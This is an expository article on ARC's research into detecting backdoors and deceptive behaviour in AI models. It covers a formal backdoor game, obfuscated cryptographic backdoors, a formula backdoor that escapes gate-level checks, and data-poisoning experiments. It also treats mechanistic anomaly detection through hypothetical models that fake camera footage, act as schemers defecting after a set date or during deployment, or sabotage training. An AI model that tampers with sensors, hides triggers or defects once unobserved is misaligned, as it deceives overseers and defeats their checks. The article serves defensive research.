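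To deal with this, the defender repeats the procedure, say 2,000 times with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with h(x), the defender rejects. The vote can fail on tails only if at least half of the new models are wrong about f(t). In that case, either at least a quarter of them had contaminated samples or at least a quarter made an ordinary learning error. The samples are independent and each is contaminated with probability at most 0.2, so the chance that at least a quarter are contaminated is below e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005.

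Voting does less against ordinary learning errors, because some inputs may be hard for all the new models. But a random trigger is unlikely to be one of those inputs. With an average error rate of 1 in 2,000, the probability that a quarter of the models are wrong about the same random input is at most 4 in 2,000. Over heads and tails together, the defender loses about 0.15% of games. This step would fail if the attacker could choose t, because they could pick an input that the new models always get wrong.

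A larger sample would make each model more accurate, but with ten million inputs the defender should expect up to ten disagreements in every sample, and the new models might learn the backdoor. They would learn too little from a much smaller sample. If ε is large compared with 1/d, no sample size is suitable. Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

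In a longer version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues describe a defence that gives nearly the same guarantee without learning from samples. The defender draws a random function c from the class, favouring functions close to h, and rejects if c(x) differs from h(x). The probability of drawing c is proportional to

P(c) × exp(−m|c − h|),

where P is a weighting fixed in advance, |c − h| is the probability that c and h disagree on a random input, and m controls how strongly the draw favours close functions. Since f and g are within ε of each other, replacing f by g changes the probability of drawing any c by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With mε = 0.2 this factor is about 1.5. A function drawn near g is therefore wrong about f(t) at most 1.5 times as often as one drawn near f, even though the attacker designed g with t in mind. The defender can also measure how well this works for the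 particular h, instead of relying on a worst-case bound for the whole class.

### Defence in polynomial time

Both defences are far too slow in general. The 1994 learning method takes exponential time because it searches over ways to direct the edges of a graph. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins with high probability whenever ε is below some threshold that shrinks only polynomially. They need a threshold because, by the VC theorem, no method works when ε is large.

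A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. With high probability, the learned function must be right on nearly all inputs, whatever their distribution. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning algorithm in place of the slow one and take a vote as before.

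The converse is false, although the counterexample is artificial. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them, because a function's answers on some inputs give no information about its answers on others. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal choice of g and the defender wins by always accepting. In a second version, each function's description also lists one input that the function treats as a special case. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, and the defender catches it by checking whether x is the listed input.

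Random functions need enormous tables, so the proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace this source. They do not have a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. One candidate is polynomial-size Boolean formulas, which are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard. Nobody knows whether they are defendable.

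### An obfuscated backdoor that wins the game

The attacker wins when the function class is all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class.

The hidden-string program is not enough to prove this, because the defender in this game has t. The defender can check whether G(t) = y or, if the code is obfuscated, compare the program with a relearned spam filter. The attacker needs a function whose values at other inputs don't let the defender work out its value at t.

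A pseudorandom function C_K has a secret key K, and its answers look like coin tosses to anyone who does not have the key. However, the backdoored program g has to compute C_K correctly on every input except t, so it must contain something like the key. A defender who extracted the key could calculate C_K(t) and notice that g gives the opposite answer.

A puncturable pseudorandom function solves this problem for the attacker. From K and t, the attacker can compute a punctured key that gives the right value of C_K on every input except t. C_K(t) still looks like a random bit to an efficient observer who holds only the punctured key. The proof compares three programs.

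- The original f is an obfuscated program that computes C_K with the full key.
- A program used only in the proof computes C_K with the punctured key and has the correct value C_K(t) stored for the input t. The attacker obfuscates it too.
- The backdoored g is built in the same way, except that the stored value is the opposite of C_K(t).

The original and the intermediate program give the same answer on every input, so iO makes them indistinguishable (after padding to equal size), even to someone who knows t. The intermediate program and g differ in only one stored bit. Anyone who could tell them apart could use the punctured key to distinguish C_K(t) from its opposite, which contradicts the security of the pseudorandom function. Because t was chosen at random, f together with t looks just like f together with a fresh random input. Together, these steps mean the defender cannot tell heads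 from tails.

Here f and g disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The VC dimension of a class is at most the number of bits needed to describe a function in it. For circuits with million-bit descriptions and n = 128, the VC theorem therefore bounds this defender's probability of losing at about 4 × 10⁻³². An efficient defender loses about half the games on the same circuits.

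A defender who has the attacker's key K wins immediately by computing C_K(x) and rejecting x if the result differs from h(x), without having to undo the obfuscation. ARC suggests that the attacker may not need iO if a pseudorandom function has punctured keys that hide which input is missing.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at each branching point and goes left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random, a defender can recognise a trigger for such a tree in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. The defender follows the input's path through the tree, counts how many different bits are tested, and rejects the input if the number is too high.

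Suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, and the defender wants to win at least 99% of the time. The defender then rejects an input if its path uses 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches a given leaf at the end of a 17-bit path with probability 2⁻¹⁷, or 1 in 131,072. Even if the original tree had 1,000 such leaves, less than 1% of random inputs would reach any of them, so on heads the defender wrongly rejects less than 1% of the time.

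On tails, the trigger t is also a random input, so with probability above 99% its path in the original tree f uses at most 16 bits. Let k be the number of bits on its path in the backdoored tree g. Any input that matches t on every bit that either path uses reaches the same leaf as t in both trees, so f and g give different outputs on it, as they do on t. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽¹⁶⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs. The attacker may corrupt at most a fraction 10⁻¹⁰, so k must be at least 18, and the defender rejects. The attacker can make the backdoor rare only by having the tree check many bits of the trigger, which makes the trigger's path long enough for the defender to detect.

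A defender could also relearn the tree in polynomial time by running it on inputs they choose, much as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do for shallow trees. Known algorithms of this kind run the tree at least on the order of n times, whereas the path-length defence runs it once and draws no samples from D.

The short proof depends on the uniform distribution because it multiplies by ½ for each bit on a path. If some bits were strongly correlated, a long path could still be likely. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast defences exist for other functions that are constant on large regions of input space, and perhaps for other distributions.

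### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the structure of h's computation at x. Checking the length of a path in a decision tree is mechanistic, but distillation isn't, because it uses only h's answers.

A natural way to extend the idea to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates, is to watch the gates. The defender works out how often each gate receives each combination of 0s and 1s on random inputs, and rejects x if some gate receives a combination that is very rare. Thomas Read found a backdoor that escapes this check. The original formula is

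f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁.

The backdoored formula g keeps a running value v. It starts with v = x₁, and for each k from 2 to n − 1 it replaces v by

(v OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ.

The final v is the output. If xₙ = 1, each step sets v to xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, as in the original. If xₙ = 0, each step replaces v by v AND xₖ, so the output is 1 only if all bits from x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are 1. The original returns 0 whenever xₙ = 0. The two formulas therefore disagree on exactly one input, where xₙ = 0 and every other bit is 1.

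On this trigger, v stays at 1 throughout, and each OR gate receives a 1 from v and a 0 from its other input. Random inputs with xₙ = 1 produce the same combination whenever the previous bit is 1 and the current bit is 0, and this case alone accounts for one input in eight. Every gate in g receives every possible combination of inputs with probability at least ⅛, so a check of individual gates finds nothing unusual.

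The backdoor becomes obvious if the defender rewrites g as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

With n = 41, the bracket on the left equals 1 on the trigger and on fewer than one in a trillion random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence might rewrite formulas before checking them, but they have no general procedure for doing so. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure of this sort can succeed on every polynomial-size circuit. Boolean formulas are a more restricted class, and the theorem does not settle whether such a procedure exists for them.

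The defender could also leave g as it is and look at pairs of values. The final v is 1 while xₙ is 0 on only one input in 2ⁿ. An attacker who expected this might try to spread the signs of the backdoor over larger groups of gates, and the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size.

### Does a winning strategy help against deceptive alignment?

In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton motivated the game by pointing out that current alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are good at improving a model's average behaviour on familiar inputs but give no worst-case guarantee.

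The VC theorem's condition for successful defence plausibly holds for deceptive alignment. ARC argues that ε would have to be small for deceptive alignment to survive training. If a deceptive model disagreed with a well-behaved one much more often than once in d inputs, where d is about the number of parameters, then a training set of about d inputs would contain many disagreements, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour.

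ARC nevertheless doubts that distillation plus ensembling would work against deceptive alignment. The vote succeeds against a random trigger because fresh models are unlikely to get that input wrong, but a deceptive model would not defect at random. The fresh models also come from the same kind of training as the suspect one, so if that training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again. The fresh models could then all defect on the same input and fail to outvote the suspect one. The alternative defence, which samples functions near h, has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues think it shows more promise. ARC worries that many ways of preferring "normal" functions over strange ones would favour deceptive models, because reasoning from goals is a strategy that works in many situations.

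Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. If a defender could identify the part of a model that detects whether it is in training, they could watch for an unusual output from that part. This would not require a random trigger or a fresh model. But the only mechanistic defence they have fully worked out for a natural class is for decision trees, where the defender can count the length of a path. A language model has nothing as convenient to measure.

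### Other versions of the game

Since a random trigger is a poor model of a deliberate defection, ARC proposes other ways to restrict the attacker. One is to let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. An AI system that waits for the solution to a hard mathematical puzzle would fit this version. Another is to limit the attacker's computing time. A third is to show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, which is analogous to watching a training run. In the obfuscated construction, this record would contain K, so the defender would win.

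ARC also suggests requiring f to be learned from a dataset. If the attacker can alter part of that dataset, the attack is data poisoning, which most backdoor experiments use. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies a related setting where the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and can teach the model this rule only through the labels of the training examples. Kaneko asks whether the attacker can install a rule that no efficient defender could reconstruct.

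An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. If training on the poisoned data produces a model that fires on the right inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, and the defender can run the same procedure to learn it too. The attacker in ARC's construction avoids this limit by writing the circuit directly.

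Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results modulo 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models learned the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. On the hard rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance level, even though the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly. The cryptographic hardness results apply to much longer lists, so this experiment is evidence only about what ordinary gradient training can learn.

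Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which ARC's defender never receives. In another experiment, Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model. A prompt was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by whether the model gave the attacker's response. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. At k = 10, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The secret strings were fixed and the attacker's response was always the same sentence, so the defender knew what to search for. A developer worried about deceptive alignment may not know what a defection would look like, and may have no example until the model first defects.

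## ARC's proposal to ask whether an output arose for the usual reason

A developer who has never seen a model defecting still has many examples of it behaving well. In 2022 Paul Christiano of ARC proposed using those examples to explain how the model produces its usual outputs, then flagging any new output produced in some other way. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it informally. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves.

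### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. The owner has a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and uses it to choose among plans for guarding the diamond. A plan looks good if the model predicts footage of the diamond in its place. But the footage looks the same if a robber takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, so the owner cannot tell from the model's output whether the diamond is safe.

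Footage of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to show the same object consistently across several cameras and over time, so a model that often predicts this pattern does not do so by accident. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of why the pattern comes out so often, meaning an account in terms of the weights and the input distribution. It sets aside what it calls the teleological explanation, that training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds stay where they are, because after training the weights alone determine what the model does with an input.

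Suppose the model works by simulating physics. The mechanistic explanation is then roughly that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so they reflect light the same way in every frame. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage does not change, but this explanation no longer applies. The image now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap was a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

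### The abstract problem

Let f be a function that takes an input x and returns a number. In the vault example, f runs the model on a plan and returns 1 if the predicted footage shows the diamond and 0 if it does not. Let D be a clean data set, on which the owner is confident that the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Over D, the value of f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, the problem is to say how much of the deviation

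f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on D, and how much comes from new ones. If half the plans in D keep the diamond on camera, E[f] is 0.5. A new plan with f(x\*) = 1 deviates by 0.5, and the owner wants to know how much of that the familiar locks and guards account for.

A backdoor is a special case in which D consists of ordinary inputs, f is the output of the backdoored model, and a trigger changes f through a mechanism that does not affect f on D. Christiano recommended backdoor detection as a first test for any anomaly detection method, because researchers can plant the unusual mechanism and immediately check whether a detector finds it.

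MAD differs from ordinary outlier detection because it is concerned with how f handles an input, not with how unusual the input looks. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC compared ordinary outlier detection to a factory that measures its widgets and discards any that lie several standard deviations from the average. If a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen and adds them by the same procedure, that is not an anomaly for MAD. A trigger for the hidden-string program is an anomaly even though it looks like any other random string, because the program processes it differently from every other input.

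ARC suggested a test case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally by one cell every four steps. Two sensors monitor cells (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. Two separate gliders can produce the same readings if they arrive at the right moments. Neither situation looks odd, and a model trained to predict the sensors would give the same output for both but reach it in different ways.

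A defender could look for outliers among the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023), a short talk on ARC's work, gives two reasons why this may fall short. A simple outlier test gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, although some directions hardly affect the output. It can also miss anomalies that appear only in combinations of activations. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on D. Any one or two of them can look like independent coin tosses, so an input that makes the product −1 passes any test that covers only one or two at a time. Neyman proposes finding the features that explain why the model scores well on D, predicting the score on x\* from those features alone, and raising an alarm if the prediction is lower than the actual score.

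### Scoring an input by the least favourable explanation

A large model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe. The owner does not know which of them are good, since humans may not be able to read a mechanistic explanation. A few may be bad, because tampering can still occur on D with small probability despite the owner's care. ARC's algorithm requires only an upper limit on how much the bad reasons contribute.

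1. Find an explanation π of why the model often predicts, on D, that the diamond will look safe.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of this effect that bad reasons contribute on D.
3. Form sub-explanations by keeping some of the mechanisms in π and leaving out the others. Retain every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on D. ARC calls these "plausibly good".
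4. For a new input on which the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, calculate how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest of these values is the input's score, and a low score raises an alarm.

Step 3 must retain the sub-explanation that contains all the good reasons and none of the bad ones, because the bad reasons contribute less than ε. The owner cannot identify this sub-explanation, so the algorithm takes the worst case over all the retained ones. If an input looks good purely because of tampering, the all-good sub-explanation accounts for none of its apparent goodness, so the score is zero.

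Suppose π consists of five separate reasons, and each input looks safe for exactly one of those reasons. The table shows how much each reason contributes on D and what score the algorithm gives to a new input that depends on that reason.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of the effect on D | Score if ε = 1% | Score if ε = 0.5% | Score if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the door stays locked | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
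| a guard turns the robber away | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| an alarm frightens the robber off | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the robber's drill breaks | 0.6% | 0% | 0% or 100%, see below | 100% |
| someone tampers with the cameras | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With ε = 1%, the algorithm may leave out the broken drill, the tampering or both, since the other three reasons still cover 99.2% of the effect. It catches the tampering but also raises a false alarm whenever a drill breaks. With ε = 0.5%, the broken drill contributes too much to leave out, so the score is 100% if the owner knows the shares exactly. If the owner estimates them from 1,000 inputs, there is a nearly even chance that five or fewer involve a broken drill, in which case the score drops to 0%. With ε = 0.1%, the limit is below the true share of tampering, so the tampering passes as normal.

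If there are N such reasons, false alarms affect at most a fraction Nε of ordinary inputs, because a reason can cause false alarms only if its share is ε or less. The owner therefore needs an ε above the share of bad reasons but well below 1/N. The VC theorem for ARC's game has a similar condition, with the VC dimension in place of N. ARC gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common kinds of object permanence explain the footage and ε is one in a billion. The algorithm can then leave out any one kind, so every ordinary input raises an alarm.

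ARC considers such false alarms manageable. The owner can clean D more thoroughly and lower ε, or ask the AI for a batch of plans whose reasons are as varied as those in D. If 0.6% of the plans in a batch rely on a broken drill and 0.2% on tampering, even the least favourable sub-explanation covers 99.2% of the batch.

### Why a sub-explanation cannot be a trained classifier

Five reasons give 2⁵ = 32 possible sub-explanations, of which only four are plausibly good at ε = 1%. ARC stresses that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad.

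If any rule for sorting inputs into "explained" and "unexplained" counted as a sub-explanation, every input would score zero. For every x\*, some rule would accept all inputs except those extremely close to x\*, and so cover practically all of D but not x\*. Terms in a sum prevent this because the algorithm cannot leave out a reason for one input only. To ignore the locked door at x\*, it must ignore it throughout D and lose 80% of the effect.

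We are not given a list of five separate reasons for a neural network's output, and ARC does not expect real explanations to divide so neatly. It hopes to get suitable terms from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming independence until someone gives a reason for dependence. In 2022 ARC was studying backdoors in the special case where tracking variances and covariances through the network can predict how much a model's output varies on D.

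### An honest plan that nobody has seen before

A more serious kind of false alarm arises when the AI does something new for a good purpose. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in D. The diamond then looks safe because nobody has touched it. When a robber comes, the AI may stop him, or it may let him take the diamond and then fake the footage itself. Both are new reasons for the diamond to look safe, so the algorithm flags both.

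Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. In a procedure Xu described, people inspect each flagged output and add its mechanism to an approved list if it is harmless. He argued that this is workable if new inputs come from the same distribution as D. With a million clean samples, he expected a false-alarm rate on the order of one in a million. That rate is optimistic if rare mechanisms are collectively common. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next input uses an unseen mechanism is the fraction of samples whose mechanism occurred only once. If 1,000 of the million samples have such a mechanism, the false-alarm rate is about one in 1,000.

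Inspection does not work when the AI has to act in ways that people do not understand. Xu gives the example of an AI that must deflect a meteor by some unprecedented means, and Filan describes one that can save the diamond only by beating the devil at chess. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, while leaving the AI free to keep it in the vault for any reason.

ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is in place in half the cases in D, so each sensor detects it about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it in 25% of cases, but both detect it in about 50% because the diamond sets off both. This shared cause distinguishes the diamond's presence from whatever kept it there and from whatever might fool a single sensor.

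ARC changes the algorithm to explain the joint reading, in which both sensors detect a diamond. As before, a sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of the joint readings on D. For the new input, it must also account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately. The score is the smallest part of the joint reading that any such sub-explanation accounts for.

Xu's conversation with Filan includes an example with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber, lever 4 makes the camera show a diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the plate. Faking both readings costs two dollars and building the wall costs three, so a planner that picks the cheapest way to get good readings will fake them.

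Suppose ε is 0.1% and that in D each sensor gives a false reading once in a thousand cases, independently of the other. Only about one joint reading in a million is due to two simultaneous errors, so the algorithm can leave out the term for simultaneous errors and still explain D almost as well. When the planner pulls levers 4 and 5, a sub-explanation can therefore cover the camera reading and the plate reading separately without covering the joint reading, and the score is zero.

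By contrast, the algorithm raises no alarm when a wall keeps the diamond in place, even though D contains no walls. Any sub-explanation that covers the camera reading must include the fact that the wall kept the diamond in place. It must also include the link from the diamond to the joint reading, because that link accounts for nearly all the joint readings in D. Together, they cover the joint reading on the new input.

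The method relies on explanations that can leave out some logical consequences of their claims and that need a separate term for a coincidence. Such an explanation can say that each sensor detects a diamond without saying that both do, which may seem absurd. Filan objected that the AI's wish to make the diamond look safe is a shared cause of both false readings. Xu replied that a wish does not cause the readings and that the explanation would have to describe how the action fools each sensor, but he called this area confusing. By the end of 2022, ARC had mostly put the remedy aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

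### Tampering that stops halfway

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 published a critique of the plan later that year. He expected frequent false alarms when an AI did something new but legitimate. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He could not see how any boundary would count this as the usual reason but count sensor tampering as unusual. He suspected that even an unfamiliar make of drill might set off the alarm, while his former colleagues thought it would take something much stranger. He added that the disagreement had little content while there was no algorithm to argue about.

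He also described ARC's later idea for telling tampering from honest protection by checking what happens when the AI carries out only part of its plan. If an honest AI skips locking the door, the robber takes the diamond and every camera shows an empty vault. But the cameras contradict each other if a dishonest AI fools only one of them. The owner could give the predictive model random parts of a plan and look for contradictions in the footage it predicts.

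The former researcher thought this might be useful, but had several doubts. A plan with 20 steps has over a million possible subsets, although a cleverer search might reduce the work. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering. Carrying out half of the hiring plan would then produce either a complete deception or none, and the footage would be consistent in both cases. Honest plans can fail the test too. If the robber is trying to fool the cameras and the AI defends each one, carrying out half of the defence leaves only some cameras showing the truth. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

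Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might deal with hired tamperers, since one part of the explanation would be "they will fool the second camera". But an explanation of honest protection also has parts, such as the fact that gravity is constant, and he did not know what the predicted footage would look like with that part deleted. He also did not see why heuristic explanations would be a particularly good tool for such tests, when one could instead delete actions or add noise to the model's activations.

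A researcher still at ARC, giving a personal view, agreed that false alarms were among the most serious objections, and reported that Christiano still thought they could be overcome. The researcher argued that a way to explain neural networks would probably be useful even if the plans for MAD had to change.

### A schemer with one constant motive

Christiano hoped that MAD would also expose deceptive alignment. He imagined a model that predicts videos but whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips made. It predicts accurately in training because it would not survive otherwise, then gives false predictions in deployment to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active in both cases, but its outputs vary for different reasons. In training they vary with its beliefs about the videos while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment they vary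 with its strategy.

The former ARC researcher objected that such a model always acts for the same reason, which is to gain the most power in the long run. It might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case D is not clean.

Xu had answered a version of the first objection in 2023. Filan had proposed a model that checks the date, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training ends on day 40, any explanation of the model's good behaviour on D must include that the check always found a date before day 50. That part of the explanation stops being true on day 50. The comparison in the hidden-string program reveals a trigger in the same way. A desire for power does not by itself explain good behaviour in training, so a sufficiently detailed explanation must also include the model's belief that it had no opportunity to defect.

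This reply works only if the explanation is detailed enough, and more detail causes more false alarms. Xu conceded that a model trained entirely before 2024 would trigger an alarm the first time it was given a date in 2024. His answer also doesn't help if the sabotage began during training. The former researcher never understood why any level of detail should catch every schemer without constant false alarms.

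After an alarm, the developer can shut the model down and retrain it on the input that caused the defection. ARC admits this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the output even after the alarm.

### A slow trusted model as the standard

ARC often studies a simpler problem, called safe distillation, which avoids arguments about which reasons count as usual. A developer has a trusted model T that solves problems by very long reasoning, and trains a faster model U to give the same answers. U may be a schemer that agrees with T only during training. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, without running T and in about the time U takes to run. This defines an anomaly exactly, at least for yes-or-no questions. Detection seems possible because U has learned to solve the same problems and probably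 contains the information needed to predict T's answer.

According to the former researcher, ARC thinks MAD can work only if ARC can do safe distillation. He doubted that having T would help. The rough idea was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and use them to read off T's likely answer. In his example, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation in exponential time, and U is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but there is no reason to expect U's activations to correspond to steps in T's search. He saw the same difficulty when T writes out a long chain of reasoning and U answers immediately.

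He also considered a T that searches the web or consults people. Any explanation of why U agrees with it would have to include facts about what is on the web, which nobody can derive from the weights of U or T. ARC later answered this point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), accepting that facts about the outside world have to come from samples and requiring a mechanistic understanding only of the model. This answer does not supply the missing correspondence between a chess network and an exhaustive search.

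### Where obfuscation defeats the method

MAD can separate good mechanisms from bad ones only if π lists them as separate terms. If π combined the locked door and the tampering in a single term, no sub-explanation could keep one without the other, and tampering would score 100%.

For the hidden-string program, a suitable explanation is easy to find because the comparison with y is a separate step in the code. The obfuscated pseudorandom circuit from ARC's game also has a short explanation. The circuit computes the function with a punctured key, except at t, where it returns a stored bit. On random inputs, the stored bit accounts for a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of outputs, so the algorithm could leave that term out and would flag t immediately. The attacker can write this explanation down, but a defender can't find it efficiently from the circuit, because doing so would win the game, which the theorem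 of Christiano and colleagues rules out.

The intermediate program in their proof is an even harder case for MAD. It behaves exactly like the original, but at t it reads the answer from memory instead of calculating it, and the obfuscation hides this difference in mechanism even from a defender who knows t.

Obfuscation therefore prevents us from finding an explanation, even where one exists and would be easy to use. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding explanations as the plan's main technical risk, a greater risk than defining an explanation or checking whether it covers a given output.

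ARC's preferred way to rule out sensor tampering was to show that sufficiently different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. In ARC's essay on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough for the purpose. The obfuscated circuit does not refute every version, because a fast test exists (checking whether the input equals t), but the defender cannot find it. ARC's primality example raises a similar worry. People knew the simple primality test for many years before they knew better ones, so a training process might also find a mechanism without finding a way to tell it from its imitations.

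If no efficient test for tampering exists, MAD fails and so do other approaches. Training a model to report tampering honestly would not work, because the model could not learn to recognise tampering, and reading its internals would not help either. ARC's fallback ideas include making the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond, and formalising what it means for a model to know that it is tampering. ARC has not worked out either idea in detail.

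ARC's 2026 answer to obfuscation is to observe the model during training. ARC grants that analysing a finished model's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had deliberately obfuscated them. It hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it, so that it never has to extract the explanation from the finished model.

### MAD within ARC in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View* lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's programme. Its author, who speaks for himself and not for all of ARC, writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that there is no serious evidence for it. He cannot say how MAD would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. If it worked, he would expect it to solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its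 developers did not intend. For now, MAD is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models perform well.

Xu was already cautious in 2023, when he told Filan that most likely none of it would work. He added that if any of it did, both detecting rare defections and handling honest novelty would probably work.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which he wrote when he came back as executive director, Christiano still expects that explaining a regularity will help developers train a model according to what causes the regularity. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the harder problem.

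In a discussion of the same post, Christiano described how a developer could use good explanations before anyone solves MAD. The developer could estimate the probability that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated a given incident. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the calculation doesn't use the word "trying". It would not rise if the takeover were so thorough that no investigation could reveal it. For that case, he wrote, researchers will still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

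## ARC's conjecture that every surprising behaviour has a short explanation

MAD needs an explanation of a model's usual behaviour, but one may not exist. A network might perform well through millions of unrelated accidents that no short explanation could cover. In 2023 ARC formulated a conjecture that would rule this out for a simple kind of circuit, and in 2025 it published the conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC's confidence in its wider programme depends partly on this conjecture. The explanations ARC has in mind are heuristic arguments, which can support a conclusion without proving it.

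### Estimates that assume independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If they can estimate the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how the events are related, they multiply the two to estimate the probability that both happen, and revise that estimate if they later find a connection.

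The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000 ≈ 6,160 twin pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,320. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, to 9,240, because the chance that 3 divides neither number is ⅓ for x and x + 2, compared with ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 for two unrelated numbers. Similar corrections for all larger primes bring the estimate to about 8,140, compared with the true count of 8,169.

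The correction for odd numbers was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen by chance, and that someone who selects arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

A single correction can also overturn an estimate. The same starting assumption again predicts about 6,160 pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1 below one million. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

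The rule applies to circuits too. In a small circuit that Christiano and colleagues analyse, two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, and each AND gate outputs 1 with probability ⅜ on random inputs. If the AND gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × ⅜ × ⅝ = 30/64. But they share an input, and both output 1 on two of the eight possible input combinations. Accounting for this overlap gives the exact probability, ⅜ + ⅜ − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

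A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that does this kind of reasoning. It takes a description of a quantity X and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₖ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₖ). It always returns a number, even with no arguments, unlike a proof verifier, which outputs no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

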